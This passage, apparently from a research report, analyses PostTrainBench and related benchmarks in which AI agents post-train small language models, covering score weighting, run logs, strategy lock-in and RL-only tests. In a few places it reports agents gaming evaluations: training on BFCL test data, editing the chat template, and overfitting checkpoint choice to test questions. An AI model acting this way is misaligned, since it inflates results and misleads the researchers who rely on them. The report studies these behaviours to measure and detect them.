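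The agent is told never to ask the user for feedback. It may use any training method and any public data, but it may not train on the target test's questions or answers, change the evaluation script, or fine-tune a different model. Afterwards, another AI agent checks the code for violations, and a flagged run gets the base model's score.

The agent can run the evaluation script as often as it likes, so it can choose between checkpoints by their scores on the final test. PostTrainBench therefore doesn't reward an agent for setting aside separate validation questions. Choosing checkpoints this way can inflate the score slightly, as with MLE-Bench Revised. It would also distort the comparison in the GSM8K experiment if the agent tried more checkpoints for one model than for the other.

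### A run that lost nearly six hours

Rank and colleagues published a condensed log of a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 used Claude Code to train Gemma-3-4B for HumanEval. Opus first wrote a seven-item task list, checked the clock and the GPU, and tested the base model, which solved none of 20 problems.

Opus then searched the web for a public dataset of programming exercises and wrote an SFT script that used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Opus also wrote a filter to remove training examples that defined functions from HumanEval. The filter looked for just over 70 function names, but HumanEval has 164 problems, so it could have missed some of those examples.

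The first training run was far too big, with two passes over 203,178 examples. It was 38% done after 5 hours and 43 minutes, and then the command timed out. Opus could have worked out from the first few minutes of training that the full run would take about 15 hours.

With just under four hours left, Opus cut the data to 20,000 examples, made one pass through them and doubled the batch size. This time training finished, but the evaluation script couldn't load the model. Opus worked out that Gemma 3 also handles images and needs a configuration file for them, which it downloaded. The model then solved 28.7% of 150 problems. With 48 minutes left, Opus started another training run, with two passes through 30,000 examples, and the resulting model solved 37.3%, or 56 of the 150. Opus took 9 hours and 20 minutes in total.

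Opus handled the loading error well and recovered from a mistake that used up more than half its time. But it could have avoided the mistake by timing 50 training steps before starting the full job. In a GRPO run, timing the first steps is necessary but not enough, because the model's answers may get longer as it trains, which would make each step slower. The agent would need to update its time estimate and save checkpoints during the night.

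### How seven scores become one

PostTrainBench first averages an agent's results on each test over the four base models. It then takes a weighted average over the seven tests. Each test's weight depends on the gap between the average scores of the official instruct models and the untrained base models:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{s_i^{\text{instruct}} - s_i^{\text{base}}}, \qquad \hat{w}_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

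On GSM8K, the base models average 20.4% and the instruct models 87.0%. The gap is 66.6, and 1/66.6 is about 0.0150. The same calculation for all seven tests gives numbers that add up to 0.1606, so the weight of GSM8K is 0.0150/0.1606, or about 0.093. These are the published weights, with the scores of the March paper's best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code:

| Test | Base (%) | Opus 4.6 (%) | Instruct (%) | Weight | Points Opus 4.6 added to the total |
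|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 1.7 | 5.0 | 29.2 | 0.2265 | 0.75 |
| ArenaHard-Writing | 1.3 | 7.8 | 70.2 | 0.0904 | 0.59 |
| BFCL | 1.5 | 75.9 | 85.0 | 0.0746 | 5.55 |
| GPQA | 8.5 | 25.5 | 36.2 | 0.2246 | 3.82 |
| GSM8K | 20.4 | 41.0 | 87.0 | 0.0936 | 1.93 |
| HealthBench-Easy | 9.5 | 18.8 | 43.3 | 0.1841 | 1.71 |
| HumanEval | 12.8 | 24.7 | 71.5 | 0.1061 | 1.26 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 23.2 | 51.1 | | 15.6 |

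In the order of the table, the base models' total is

$$0.385 + 0.118 + 0.112 + 1.909 + 1.909 + 1.749 + 1.358 \approx 7.5$$

where each term is a weight multiplied by a score. For Opus 4.6, the same sum is

$$1.133 + 0.705 + 5.662 + 5.727 + 3.838 + 3.461 + 2.621 \approx 23.15$$

which matches the published 23.2 apart from rounding.

Rank and colleagues note that the formula gives more weight to harder tests, where official post-training achieved less. One percentage point on AIME counts about three times as much as one on BFCL. But closing the whole gap between the base and instruct models adds the same 6.2 points to the total on every test, because the weight is the inverse of the gap. The total is therefore the average share of the gap that an agent closes, rescaled so that closing none of it scores 7.5 and closing all of it scores 51.1. Opus 4.6 closed about 36% of the gap on average,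 ranging from 9% on ArenaHard-Writing to 89% on BFCL.

### A third of the gain comes from function calling

BFCL contributed 5.55 points, or 36%, of Opus 4.6's 15.6-point gain. With no improvement on BFCL and the same scores elsewhere, its total would have been 17.6.

GPQA contributed another quarter of the gain, or 3.8 points. Opus 4.6's models averaged 25.5% on GPQA, and random guessing gives 25%. A model that had learned only to answer with one of the four options would have scored nearly all of those points. Together, BFCL and GPQA account for 60% of the gain.

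BFCL also affects the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest scores of any agent in the March paper on HumanEval (42.4%) and ArenaHard-Writing, but it came 11th overall with 16.4%. It scored only 23.8% on BFCL. With Opus 4.6's BFCL score, its total would have been about 20.3%, roughly level with fourth place.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the PostTrainBench score as a measure of broad post-training competence. The design supports this description, since an agent has to work with four models and seven quite different tests, but the 2026 results give it less support because an agent could rise several places in the ranking by getting one narrow skill right.

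The overall average also varies much less between runs than the scores on individual benchmarks. Across three sets of runs, Opus 4.6's overall average had a standard deviation of 1.8 points, compared with 17.8 for its BFCL score and 19.3 for its GSM8K score. GPT-5.2 was more consistent on GSM8K, averaging 55.9% with a standard deviation of 3.0. Someone who wanted an agent to train a model on GSM8K would have had good reason to choose GPT-5.2, despite its lower overall average of 21.4%. Even the ranking by overall average is uncertain, because a 1.8-point difference between agents whose results vary this much could easily be due to chance.

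### Much of the early gain is answer formatting

The evaluation script presents questions in a chat template, a set of markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. Base models have had little or no training on this format, and they often give the right answer in a form that the checker can't parse. This is how they could score 8.5% on GPQA, well below random guessing. Rank and colleagues kept the templates fixed so that agents had to improve the models by training them rather than by rewriting the prompt.

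PostTrainBench also tested the base models without any training, removing the chat template and putting some worked examples before each question (few-shot prompting). This raised the average score from 7.5% to 18.1%. This 10.6-point gain is about two-thirds as large as the one Opus 4.6 achieved in up to ten hours per model and test.

| Test | Base, few-shot (%) | Trained by Opus 4.6 (%) |
|---|---|---|
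| AIME 2025 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| ArenaHard-Writing | 7.2 | 7.8 |
| BFCL | 1.7 | 75.9 |
| GPQA | 22.6 | 25.5 |
| GSM8K | 45.0 | 41.0 |
| HealthBench-Easy | 19.1 | 18.8 |
| HumanEval | 31.5 | 24.7 |

Without BFCL, the two columns are close. The untrained few-shot models have 18.0 weighted points to 17.5 for Opus 4.6's models, and they did better on four of the other six tests. Opus 4.6, the best agent of March 2026, had therefore taught its models function calling, but on the other tests its training had mostly brought out abilities they already had.

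BFCL scores may also depend partly on formatting. A correct answer needs exact syntax, which few-shot prompting barely helped the base models produce. SFT on public examples of function calls teaches this syntax directly. This training is useful because an agent needs to write valid calls, but it's different from improving a model's reasoning.

Rank and colleagues expect agents to get from 7.5% to around 30% fairly easily by using simple SFT to teach base models to follow instructions and format their answers. Getting close to the instruct models is harder, and they think it probably requires distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers), RL, or new methods.

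The same problem could make a small RL experiment look more successful than it was. With few-shot prompting, the untrained Qwen3-1.7B already solves 46.7% of GSM8K. If an agent reported that GRPO had raised accuracy from 20% to 47% in the chat format, the model might have learned only the format, not any arithmetic. Adding examples to the prompt wouldn't necessarily reveal this, because PostTrainBench's normal GSM8K test already includes ten. The difference between the 20.4% on that test and the few-shot 45.0% probably comes mostly from the chat template. A researcher should therefore have the agent measure the base model with and without the template before training.

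Few-shot scores are not a perfect measure of a base model's knowledge either. With few-shot prompting, Qwen3-4B solved 67.7% of HumanEval, but Gemma-3-4B solved only 0.5%. Opus 4.5 trained Gemma to 37.3%, but some of that gain could still come from better formatting if the few-shot prompt suited Gemma badly.

### When agents beat the official models

The instruct models scored 51.1%, more than twice Opus 4.6's score. The comparison is unfair to the agent because official post-training can take thousands of GPU-hours, while the agent gets ten. But an agent could score higher than 51.1%, because it can train a separate model for each test and ignore everything else, while the developers had to produce one model that could chat, write code, follow safety rules and use several languages.

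This specialisation explains how agents beat the official model in three cases that Rank and colleagues highlight:

| Base model | Test | Agent's model (%) | Official model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | BFCL | 89 | 67 |
| SmolLM3-3B | BFCL | 91 | 84 |
| Gemma-3-4B | GPQA | 33 | 31 |

The SmolLM3 result is impressive because Hugging Face, the model's developer, had specifically post-trained it to use tools. The GPQA result is much weaker evidence. The difference of two percentage points is about nine of GPQA's 448 questions, which could be luck, especially in a case picked from a large number of runs.

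GPT-5.1 Codex Max achieved the 89% with Gemma, but it couldn't do so reliably. Its average on BFCL was 30.8%, with a standard deviation of 50.8. Three scores of about 89.5%, 1.5% and 1.5% would produce those figures, and 1.5% is the base models' score. An agent can get the base score by submitting no working model or by breaking the rules, and this agent trained on BFCL's test data in some runs. The 89% shows that an agent can beat an official model on a narrow skill within ten hours, but it is much weaker evidence of what a researcher would get from a single attempt.

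### Many agents stopped before their time ran out

After one hour, agents averaged about 10–12%, only a few points above the untrained models. Scores rose with more time. Opus 4.5's levelled off after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max's kept rising up to the ten-hour limit. Rank and colleagues also tried a 20-hour limit but dropped it because agents often stopped well before ten hours.

Many agents used only a fraction of the normal time limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex usually stopped within two to three hours, and GPT-5.3-Codex at its medium setting took 53 minutes on average. Opus 4.5, in contrast, regularly checked how much time was left. Longer runs tended to score higher within each scaffold, but this doesn't prove that an agent would have done better by continuing, since it might have stopped early because its training had failed.

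For a more direct test, Rank and colleagues added entries to the spring 2026 leaderboard in which a person prompted GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early. These entries help show what a model can do in ten hours, but not what it would do unattended. An agent left to run an experiment overnight might stop before midnight with only one of the two models trained.

Claude Code needed an extra instruction for a related reason. It sometimes acted as if jobs it had started in the background would keep running after its session ended, but in PostTrainBench, ending the session also ended the jobs. Rank and colleagues therefore told it to make sure every process had finished before writing its last message. The same instruction would be sensible for an RL run.

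### Scaffold and reasoning effort

OpenCode is an open-source scaffold that works with models from several companies. For three models, the March paper has results both with OpenCode and with the scaffold made by the model's developer:

| Model | Developer's scaffold (%) | OpenCode (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 19.7 | 7.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1 | 14.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1 | 17.3 |

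GPT-5.1 Codex Max barely improved on the base models when run in OpenCode. Opus 4.5 did equally well overall in both scaffolds, but its results on individual tests differed widely. On GSM8K, for example, the models it trained averaged 28.5% in Claude Code and 54.4% in OpenCode. Each OpenCode figure in the table comes from a single set of runs, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

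A good scaffold can't make up for a weak model. Qwen3 Max scored 7.4% in Claude Code, just below the untrained models. Many of its runs ended after 30 minutes to three hours without producing usable weights.

Higher reasoning effort, a setting that makes a model think for longer before it acts, helped one model but not another:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Score (%) | Tokens per run | Average time |
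|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | Low | 15.5 | 1.1 million | 3 h 45 min |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | Medium | 19.7 | 1.0 million | 4 h 3 min |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | High | 17.2 | 1.9 million | 5 h 29 min |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Medium | 13.8 | 10.6 million | 53 min |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | High | 17.8 | 29.1 million | 1 h 39 min |

Rank and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.1 Codex Max did worse at high effort because it filled its context window more often. When that happens, the scaffold compresses the earlier part of the session, and details can get lost. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the difference between medium and high effort is only about as large as the variation between sets of runs. The risk would be serious in the length-penalty experiment, where an agent might lose the exact settings it used for the first model before it starts training the second. Writing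 the settings to a file at the beginning would prevent this.

### From 23.2% to version 1.2

Scores rose quickly over the period covered by the first version of the benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%. Opus 4.5, released two months later, scored 17.1%, and Opus 4.6 reached 23.2% in early 2026. Rank and colleagues listed Opus 4.7 as the new leader in April. The abstract of the ICML version of their paper reports 27.9% for the best agent. It gives the same 51.1% for the instruct models as before, so the two best scores appear to be comparable. If so, the best agent closed 47% of the gap to the instruct models, up from 36%.

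Some agents in the first version had edited the chat template, so in March Rank and colleagues reran the affected tests for five agents, which changed some results. A score copied from the leaderboard in February may therefore differ from the same agent's later score.

The benchmark is now at version 1.2, on which Claude Opus 5.5 reportedly leads with 43.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 41.9%. The baselines of 7.5%, 18.1% and 51.1% are for the first version, so comparing these scores with them doesn't show how much of the gap to the instruct models agents have closed. Scores from versions 1.1 and 1.2 should be compared with the baselines for their own version.

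The scores depend on the choice of tests and base models, which affects both an agent's results and the weights, since PostTrainBench calculates the weights from the gaps between base and instruct models. In the March paper, Rank and colleagues planned to release progressively harder versions of the benchmark, with newer base models and new target tests to replace those that agents had mastered.

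Removing a single test from the first version shows how much this can matter. Without BFCL, the formula would produce these totals from exactly the same runs:

| | With BFCL (%) | Without BFCL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Base models, few-shot | 18.1 | 19.4 |
| Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 18.9 |
| Instruct models | 51.1 | 48.4 |

Opus 4.6 would lose more than four points and fall behind the few-shot models, even though its work was the same. Changing the prompts or the rules could also raise or lower the scores. The real improvement behind an increase from 27.9% to 43.8% could therefore be smaller or larger than 15.9 points.

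Comparisons within version 1.2 are safer, but the two leaders, Opus 5.5 and Astra, are only 1.9 points apart. In the first version, the standard deviation between an agent's sets of runs was typically around two points and reached 4.5 for Opus 4.5. If scores in version 1.2 vary as much, the gap is too small to show which agent is better. Epoch AI's site also lists scores, but it takes them from the same public leaderboard, so they aren't independent evidence.

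### PostTrainBench Lite

OpenAI's smaller version, PostTrainBench Lite, drops Gemma-3-4B and keeps four of the tests (AIME 2025, BFCL, GSM8K and HumanEval), which leaves 12 pairings of model and test. The agent has five hours on one H100 instead of ten, and some of the datasets it might need are already on the machine.

OpenAI calculates a separate reward for each run:

$$\text{reward} = \text{clamp}\left(\frac{S_{\text{trial}} - S_{\text{base}}}{S_{\text{instruct}} - S_{\text{base}}},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

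Here, $S_{\text{trial}}$ is the score of the agent's model, and the other two are the scores of the base and instruct models. If the base model solves 20% of the problems, the instruct model 80% and the agent's model 50%, the reward is 30/60 = 0.5. A model that scores 15% gets 0, and one that scores 90% gets 1. A run that the judge classifies as cheating also gets 0.

Like the full benchmark's weighting, this reward measures the share of the gap closed, but the clamp gives an agent no extra credit for beating the official model. The SmolLM3 model that scored 91% on BFCL, compared with 84% for the official one, would earn a reward of 1. An agent therefore can't use one very high score to make up for failures elsewhere, but the reward also doesn't show by how much an agent beat the official model.

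BFCL counts for more in Lite because it's one of four tests instead of seven. An agent that matched the instruct models on BFCL and made no progress on the other three would average 0.25. In the full benchmark, the same result would close only 14% of the total gap. Lite drops GPQA, so an agent can no longer gain points by bringing a model up to random guessing. It also drops the two tests that need a model as judge, and the remaining four all have answers that could serve directly as an RL reward.

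The shorter time limit makes RL less practical, however, because even a GRPO run as small as Dang and Ngo's can take up to a day on four slower GPUs. Agents have five hours on one H100 for everything, including finding data and fixing bugs, so SFT will often be the sensible choice. A good Lite score is therefore weak evidence that an agent could run a longer RL experiment, and an agent's decision not to use RL in Lite isn't evidence that it couldn't run one.

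OpenAI publishes the Lite scores in charts and describes some of the results. It found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra were better than GPT-5.5 at preparing training data and at finishing their experiments within five hours. But both models often relied on a narrow set of strategies, and they couldn't yet reliably plan and carry out a full post-training process for different base models and tests. OpenAI gives no similar written assessment of GPT-6 Astra, so it's unclear how far these weaknesses persist in that model.

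Higher reasoning effort could also hurt performance in Lite, which OpenAI attributes to poor research decisions rather than lost context. At higher settings, both the GPT-5.6 models and earlier ones sometimes optimised too narrowly against the evaluation. For example, an agent working on GSM8K might repeatedly test checkpoints on the same 50 questions and keep whichever scored highest.

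## How agents choose a training method and when they change it

PostTrainBench lets the agent choose its training method. Rank and colleagues analysed the training scripts from the runs in their March paper and found that every agent relied mainly on SFT.

Only Claude models used GRPO, always as a second stage after SFT. Sonnet 4.6 used it in 33% of its tasks, all on tests whose answers a program can check (AIME 2025, GSM8K, GPQA and HumanEval). Opus 4.6 used it in 3%, only on AIME and GSM8K. Both agents' reward functions simply compared the trained model's answer with the correct one. No agent used PPO, an older RL method, and only Sonnet 4.6 tried DPO, once, on ArenaHard-Writing.

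Sonnet 4.6's results don't suggest that the other agents could easily have scored higher by using RL. The models it trained averaged 25.7% on GSM8K, while GPT-5.2's models, trained without RL, averaged 55.9%. Sonnet 4.6 had the best HumanEval score, but it had only one set of runs, and its scores aren't broken down by method.

Most agents put their effort into improving SFT. Opus 4.6 typically wrote three to eight or more versions of its training script per task, changing the data, format or settings. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote one or two and nearly always used LoRA, while Gemini 3.1 Pro updated all of the model's weights in about two-thirds of cases.

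These are counts of scripts, and an agent can write a script without running it. So the share of tasks in which Sonnet 4.6 trained with GRPO could be lower than 33%.

### Strategy and execution

In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, published in August 2026, Lim, Huang and colleagues examined the logs of 1,338 PostTrainBench runs, which cover 20 agent configurations in Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode. They counted a training run only if a command started updating a model's weights.

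Lim and colleagues define a strategy as the combination of training algorithm, data source and sequence of training stages. They classify everything else as execution, including the learning rate, data format and bug fixes. Moving from SFT to GRPO changes the strategy, while adding a length penalty to a GRPO reward changes only the execution.

They use this distinction to split the gap between an agent's score and the best possible score:

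$$V^* - V(\tau) = \underbrace{\left[V^* - V^*(s_1)\right]}_{\text{strategy gap}} + \underbrace{\left[V^*(s_1) - V(\tau)\right]}_{\text{execution gap}}$$

Here, $V^*$ is the best score possible with any strategy, $V^*(s_1)$ is the best score possible with the agent's first strategy, and $V(\tau)$ is the best score in the agent's run. The formula applies to runs in which the agent never changes strategy.

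Suppose the best possible GSM8K score in ten hours is 80%, the best possible with SFT alone is 70%, and an agent using SFT reaches 62%. The total gap is 18 points, of which 10 are due to strategy and 8 to execution. Better tuning could gain the agent at most 8 points. Nobody knows either of the best possible scores for a real run, so the formula can't show how large each part is.

### Agents rarely changed strategy

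Lim and colleagues compared each training run with the next one in the same log. Only 74 of the 3,557 pairs (2.1%) involved a change of strategy. The algorithm changed in 35 pairs, the data source in 38 and the training stages in one.

| Scaffold | Most common first method | Pairs with a strategy change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | SFT of all weights (71.9%) | 54 of 1,203 (4.5%) |
| Codex CLI | LoRA or similar (89.5%) | 15 of 943 (1.6%) |
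| OpenCode | SFT of all weights (66.4%) | 5 of 1,411 (0.4%) |

In a pattern called strategy lock-in, an agent commits to a training method before it has any results, then spends the rest of its time adjusting the details. The first choice seems to depend more on the agent than on the task. For every pairing of base model and test, Claude Code was more likely than Codex CLI to start by training all the model's weights.

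The 2.1% figure may be somewhat low, because the logs often didn't show where the training data came from. Only 1,401 pairs had an identifiable data source both times, and 38 of those (2.7%) had a change. If the other pairs were similar, the overall rate would be about 3.7%.

Keeping the same strategy is often reasonable. Claude Code never changed strategy on BFCL, where the models it trained averaged 86%. Its behaviour on AIME is better evidence of lock-in, because it changed strategy in only 10.6% of pairs even though its models averaged 4.9%.

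Agents changed the training algorithm in just 16 runs. They made 35 changes in total, 15 of them back to SFT, with mixed results. Switching from SFT to DPO raised one Gemma model's ArenaHard-Writing score from about 8% to 16.7%. In a SmolLM3 run, the same switch lowered the score on a stand-in for the test from 0.539 to 0.478, even though DPO's training metric improved. One switch to GRPO took a model from zero to one correct answer out of 30 on AIME.

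### A third of the runs never started training

Lim and colleagues conclude that frontier agents are "reliable executors of post-training". But by their own count, only 900 of the 1,338 runs launched any training. Adding up the runs behind their average scores gives a breakdown by scaffold:

| Scaffold | Runs | Trained a model and received a valid score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 575 | 261 (45%) |
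| Codex CLI | 369 | 308 (83%) |
| OpenCode | 394 | 243 (62%) |
| All | 1,338 | 812 (61%) |

Agents that started training usually finished (812 of 900, or 90%). This rate excludes any agents that never started, which would also be a problem for a researcher who leaves an agent alone overnight.

The counts don't show why so many runs failed. Some used weak models, such as Qwen3 Max, which often stopped early in Claude Code. The labelling may also have missed some training commands, which could help explain why Claude Code has the lowest share despite running the best agent in the March paper. The claim of reliability is probably more accurate for the strongest agents than for the whole set.

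Training that runs successfully doesn't always improve the model. In a separate run, GPT-5.2 completed 13 training runs on Qwen3-4B for GSM8K. Its final model solved 46.7% of 150 problems, while the untrained base model solved 50.7%.

### More experience improved scores but not the choice of method

Lim and colleagues then tested whether agents fail to change strategy because they lack experience, reason poorly, or don't decide to switch. They used Opus 4.6 in Claude Code to train Qwen3-1.7B for GSM8K, HumanEval and AIME. They ran each setup three times per test, with ten hours on four A800 GPUs for each run.

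To supply experience, they gave the agent three resources:

- a journal for plans, results and lessons
- a library of advice condensed from 908 documents about training software, including known RL failures
- a second agent that evaluated checkpoints and suggested what to do next

| | GSM8K (%) | HumanEval (%) | Share of gap closed, all three tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.8 | 5.5 | 0 |
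| Opus 4.6 | 64.7 | 32.0 | 48.6 |
| Opus 4.6 with added experience | 77.3 | 62.8 | 75.1 |
| Official instruct model | 88.7 | 66.5 | 100 |

The second agent helped most. Without it, the share of the gap closed fell from 75.1% to 56.8%.

Other work also suggests that experience helps agents. *AutoTrainess* (2026) reports higher PostTrainBench scores when agents receive human experience as reusable skills. Gao and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter agent on logs of post-training runs, which raised its PostTrainBench-Lite score from 5.8 to 53.3.

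Added experience closed another 26.5% of the gap, and Lim and colleagues attribute most of that gain to better execution. This counts against their claim that execution has limited room for improvement and that the main constraint lies elsewhere.

The agent didn't change strategy despite the added experience. In one run per test, it adopted all 22 of the evaluator's suggestions about execution and none of its 21 suggestions about strategy. On HumanEval, the evaluator recommended RL in 11 of 14 rounds, but the agent wrote GRPO scripts without ever launching them and trained 14 variants with SFT instead. A researcher checking whether an agent is using RL therefore needs to look for a running job, not just a finished script.

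The 0 of 21 result is less extreme than it sounds, because Lim and colleagues counted a suggestion again each time the evaluator repeated it. The agent also had some reason to stay with SFT on HumanEval. It recorded in its journal that SFT plateaued at 102 or 103 of 164 problems, or about 63%, which is close to the official model's 66.5%.

In the AIME run, the agent trained only with GRPO and ignored three suggestions to add an SFT stage, so an aversion to RL doesn't fully explain lock-in. Opus 4.6 could start an RL run without being told to, at least when it had a library of RL advice. But it then kept returning to the entropy coefficient, which controls how varied the sampled answers remain. It aborted three attempts in a row before recording that only one value was stable.

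### More reasoning brought diminishing returns

The agents with added experience used 1.8 to 9.2 times as many tokens as those without it. On GSM8K, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the last 11 million tokens added only 2.1 points. On AIME, even in the best run, about 14 million additional tokens produced one more correct answer, which could be chance.

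This evidence is weaker than the experience test because Lim and colleagues tracked token use within runs instead of giving otherwise identical agents different amounts of reasoning. In those runs, extra tokens mostly went into refining the current strategy, but a model set to think longer at the start might still choose a better one.

### A direct instruction made the agent switch

In one AIME run, a human reviewer changed the agent's training method. The agent had proposed SFT on 10,000 to 30,000 examples, but the reviewer asked for only a brief SFT stage to teach the answer format, followed by RL. After approval, the agent found that the base model could already produce the format, so it skipped SFT and used the whole budget for GRPO.

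However, the runs that began with this kind of review peaked early, and most later training runs scored zero. The agent could set up GRPO when asked, but it couldn't keep the training stable. It kept adjusting the learning rate and entropy coefficient without restoring its best checkpoint.

Lim and colleagues also tested giving the agent an instruction in the middle of a run. For each test, they returned to a saved checkpoint from one completed run, told the agent to switch to a named method, and gave it the same remaining time as in the original run. In a third version, they asked it to reconsider its strategy without naming an alternative.

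| | GSM8K | HumanEval | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original continuation (SFT) | 47.8% | 52.0% | 0 of 30 |
| Asked to reconsider (kept SFT) | 48.0% | 31.7% | 1 of 30 |
| Told to switch (GRPO) | 65.2% | 62.8% | 2 of 30 |

The largest gain was 17.44 points, on GSM8K. The agent started from a model that had already learned the answer format through SFT, then applied GRPO with the official training questions and a reward for correct answers. This setup is close to the first half of the length-penalty experiment.

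The agent kept using SFT every time it was free to choose, even after it was prompted to reconsider. A researcher who wants it to use a different method should therefore specify which one.

### Was SFT the right choice?

An agent with ten hours and one GPU may have good reasons to avoid RL. GRPO takes time to generate answers, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model would rarely solve an AIME problem, so most groups would contain only wrong answers and give GRPO no signal to learn from.

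An agent that starts with SFT is following normal practice. DeepSeek made its small R1-Distill models by plain SFT on text written by R1, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026). The standard recipes for 2022 to 2024 in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) all begin with SFT and use RL later.

Fixing a bug can also improve results more than changing the method. GLM-5.2 trained Qwen3-4B for AIME with SFT and got one or two correct answers out of 30. It then found that a configuration file was accidentally cutting answers off at 2,048 tokens. After it corrected this, each of its two trained models solved seven.

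The mid-run experiments partly answer this objection. Opus 4.6 could carry out GRPO when told to, and this worked better than continuing with SFT from the same checkpoint. So if an agent never chooses RL, that is weak evidence that it can't run it.

But these experiments don't show that RL would have been the better choice in PostTrainBench. The AIME training took about 3.5 hours on four A800s, or 14 GPU-hours. If an H100 is two to three times as fast as an A800, the same training would take roughly five to seven hours on PostTrainBench's single H100. An agent could finish it within the ten-hour limit only if it switched to RL early.

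The GSM8K comparison also started from an unusually poor run. Opus 4.6 averaged 77.3% on GSM8K in the three other runs with the same added experience, while this run ended at 47.8%. Switching to GRPO raised it only to 65.2%. On HumanEval, the switch raised a below-average run to 62.8%, the average of the other three. The instruction improved weak runs but didn't raise them above the agent's usual score without it.

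The HumanEval gain may not be due to GRPO alone, because the agent first ran SFT on new data made up of its model's own solutions that had passed tests. Lim and colleagues also chose when to switch and what to switch to after seeing how each run had ended. With one run per test, the results show that a better route existed in those three cases, but not how often switching would help.

For the length-penalty experiment, the researcher has already chosen GRPO, so an agent's reluctance to switch to it matters less. The agent's tendency to stay with one method could even help by keeping the method the same for both models. The risk is that the agent will keep tuning a GRPO run that has stopped working.

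### Method choices of newer models

The main experiments used Opus 4.6, which is several generations old. Lim and colleagues also tried Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5, but left them out because the results were unstable or contaminated. Fable 5's best HumanEval run reached 54.3%. The largest gain in that run came after the agent, still using SFT, improved the training data by changing the share of verified answers generated by the model it was training.

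*TrainExplorer* (2026), a November paper, describes a scaffold designed to prevent lock-in. Before training, a planning agent searches a library of more than 300 papers and lists suitable methods. The scaffold then changes only one component of the training process at a time, so it can tell what each change did. It runs GLM-5.2 and was tested against Claude Code with the same model:

| | TrainExplorer | Claude Code |
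|---|---|---|
| Consecutive training runs that changed the objective or data source | 37.5% | 9.5% |
| PostTrainBench score, first version | 39.0% | 31.7% |

In a HumanEval example, Claude Code reached its best score after about 4.3 hours and then kept adjusting its SFT data without raising the score. TrainExplorer tried both SFT and RL.

The planning stage may also have produced better first choices, so the higher score doesn't prove that switching more often helped. In tests on Qwen3-1.7B, removing the planning stage lowered the score from 37.8% to 32.5%, and allowing more than one change at a time lowered it to 34.2%.

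Claude Code's 9.5% is well above the 2.1% in the older logs, but this doesn't mean that GLM-5.2 often turns to RL. In six runs that Lim and colleagues examined separately, the model sometimes changed its data source, but all 24 of its successful training runs used SFT.

*TrainExplorer* also lists a score of 36.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex CLI, above the roughly 30% that Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach with simple SFT. Sol therefore probably did more than correct the answer format, but it could have done so through better data, distillation or RL. OpenAI observed that Sol often relied on a narrow set of strategies, which suggests that lock-in hadn't disappeared.

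Training on past experiments may improve an agent's choices. In *RSI-Prime*, Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GLM-5.3 on 350 logs of model-training experiments. The model made good choices of learning objective 79% of the time when trained on the full logs, and 95% of the time when they left out the poor decisions. However, GLM-5.3 itself graded the decisions in the logs, and a good choice of objective could still be SFT rather than RL.

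For the newest agents, the available evidence is mostly scores. In the results that Zheng and colleagues compiled for Qwen3-4B on version 1.2 of PostTrainBench, the models GPT-6 Astra trained scored 92.5% on GSM8K, almost level with the official model's 93.8%. On AIME, they scored 21.0%, compared with the official model's 53.3%. Those trained by Claude Fable 5.1 did slightly better on AIME, at 25.3%. These scores show that agents have become much better at post-training, but not whether Astra or Fable 5.1 used RL.

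## Tests that require agents to run reinforcement learning

When agents can use any training method, they usually choose SFT, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they can run RL. Other tests require RL, and some recent systems have agents manage RL runs that last for days. These tests and systems differ considerably in how much working software the agent starts with.

### Agent^2 RL-Bench: six tasks at three levels

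Chen and colleagues arranged the six tasks of Agent^2 RL-Bench in three levels, each adding a requirement that the one below doesn't have. At the lowest level, a rule supplies the reward, much as in the GSM8K experiment. At the highest, the agent's code has to record what the model did in an environment and what happened, then use those records to update the model before it acts again.

The highest level needs far more software. A program for GSM8K only has to sample an answer and compare its number with the correct one. A program for ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, has to run many games at once, pass each new observation to the model, turn the reply into a legal move, and reward or penalize a long series of moves based on a single success or failure at the end.

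Agents made their largest gain on ALFWorld, where one raised the trained model's success rate from 5.97% to 93.28%. Those figures are consistent with 8 and 125 wins in 134 games, the size of ALFWorld's usual set of unseen games. The agent first used SFT to teach the model how to play, then ran GRPO on games the model played during training. Chen and colleagues call this an RL-only agent, but the two scores don't show how much of the gain came from SFT.

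On DeepSearchQA, which requires a model to answer questions through many searches, the gain was 2.75 points, within the noise of the evaluation. Across five agent systems and six underlying models, supervised training dominated, and online RL was the best final method only on ALFWorld. So even a benchmark about RL can't ensure that agents rely on RL if SFT scores better within the budget. Singularity-Bench's RL task avoids this problem by prohibiting SFT. Agent^2 RL-Bench instead records every submission and code revision, so researchers can at least see which method produced a score.

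With the same scaffold, changing the model that drove the agent raised the improvement on an interactive task from almost nothing to 78 points. This result compares different models rather than repeated runs of one model, so it doesn't show how likely a successful agent is to fail on its next attempt.

### InnovatorBench: loss and reward design

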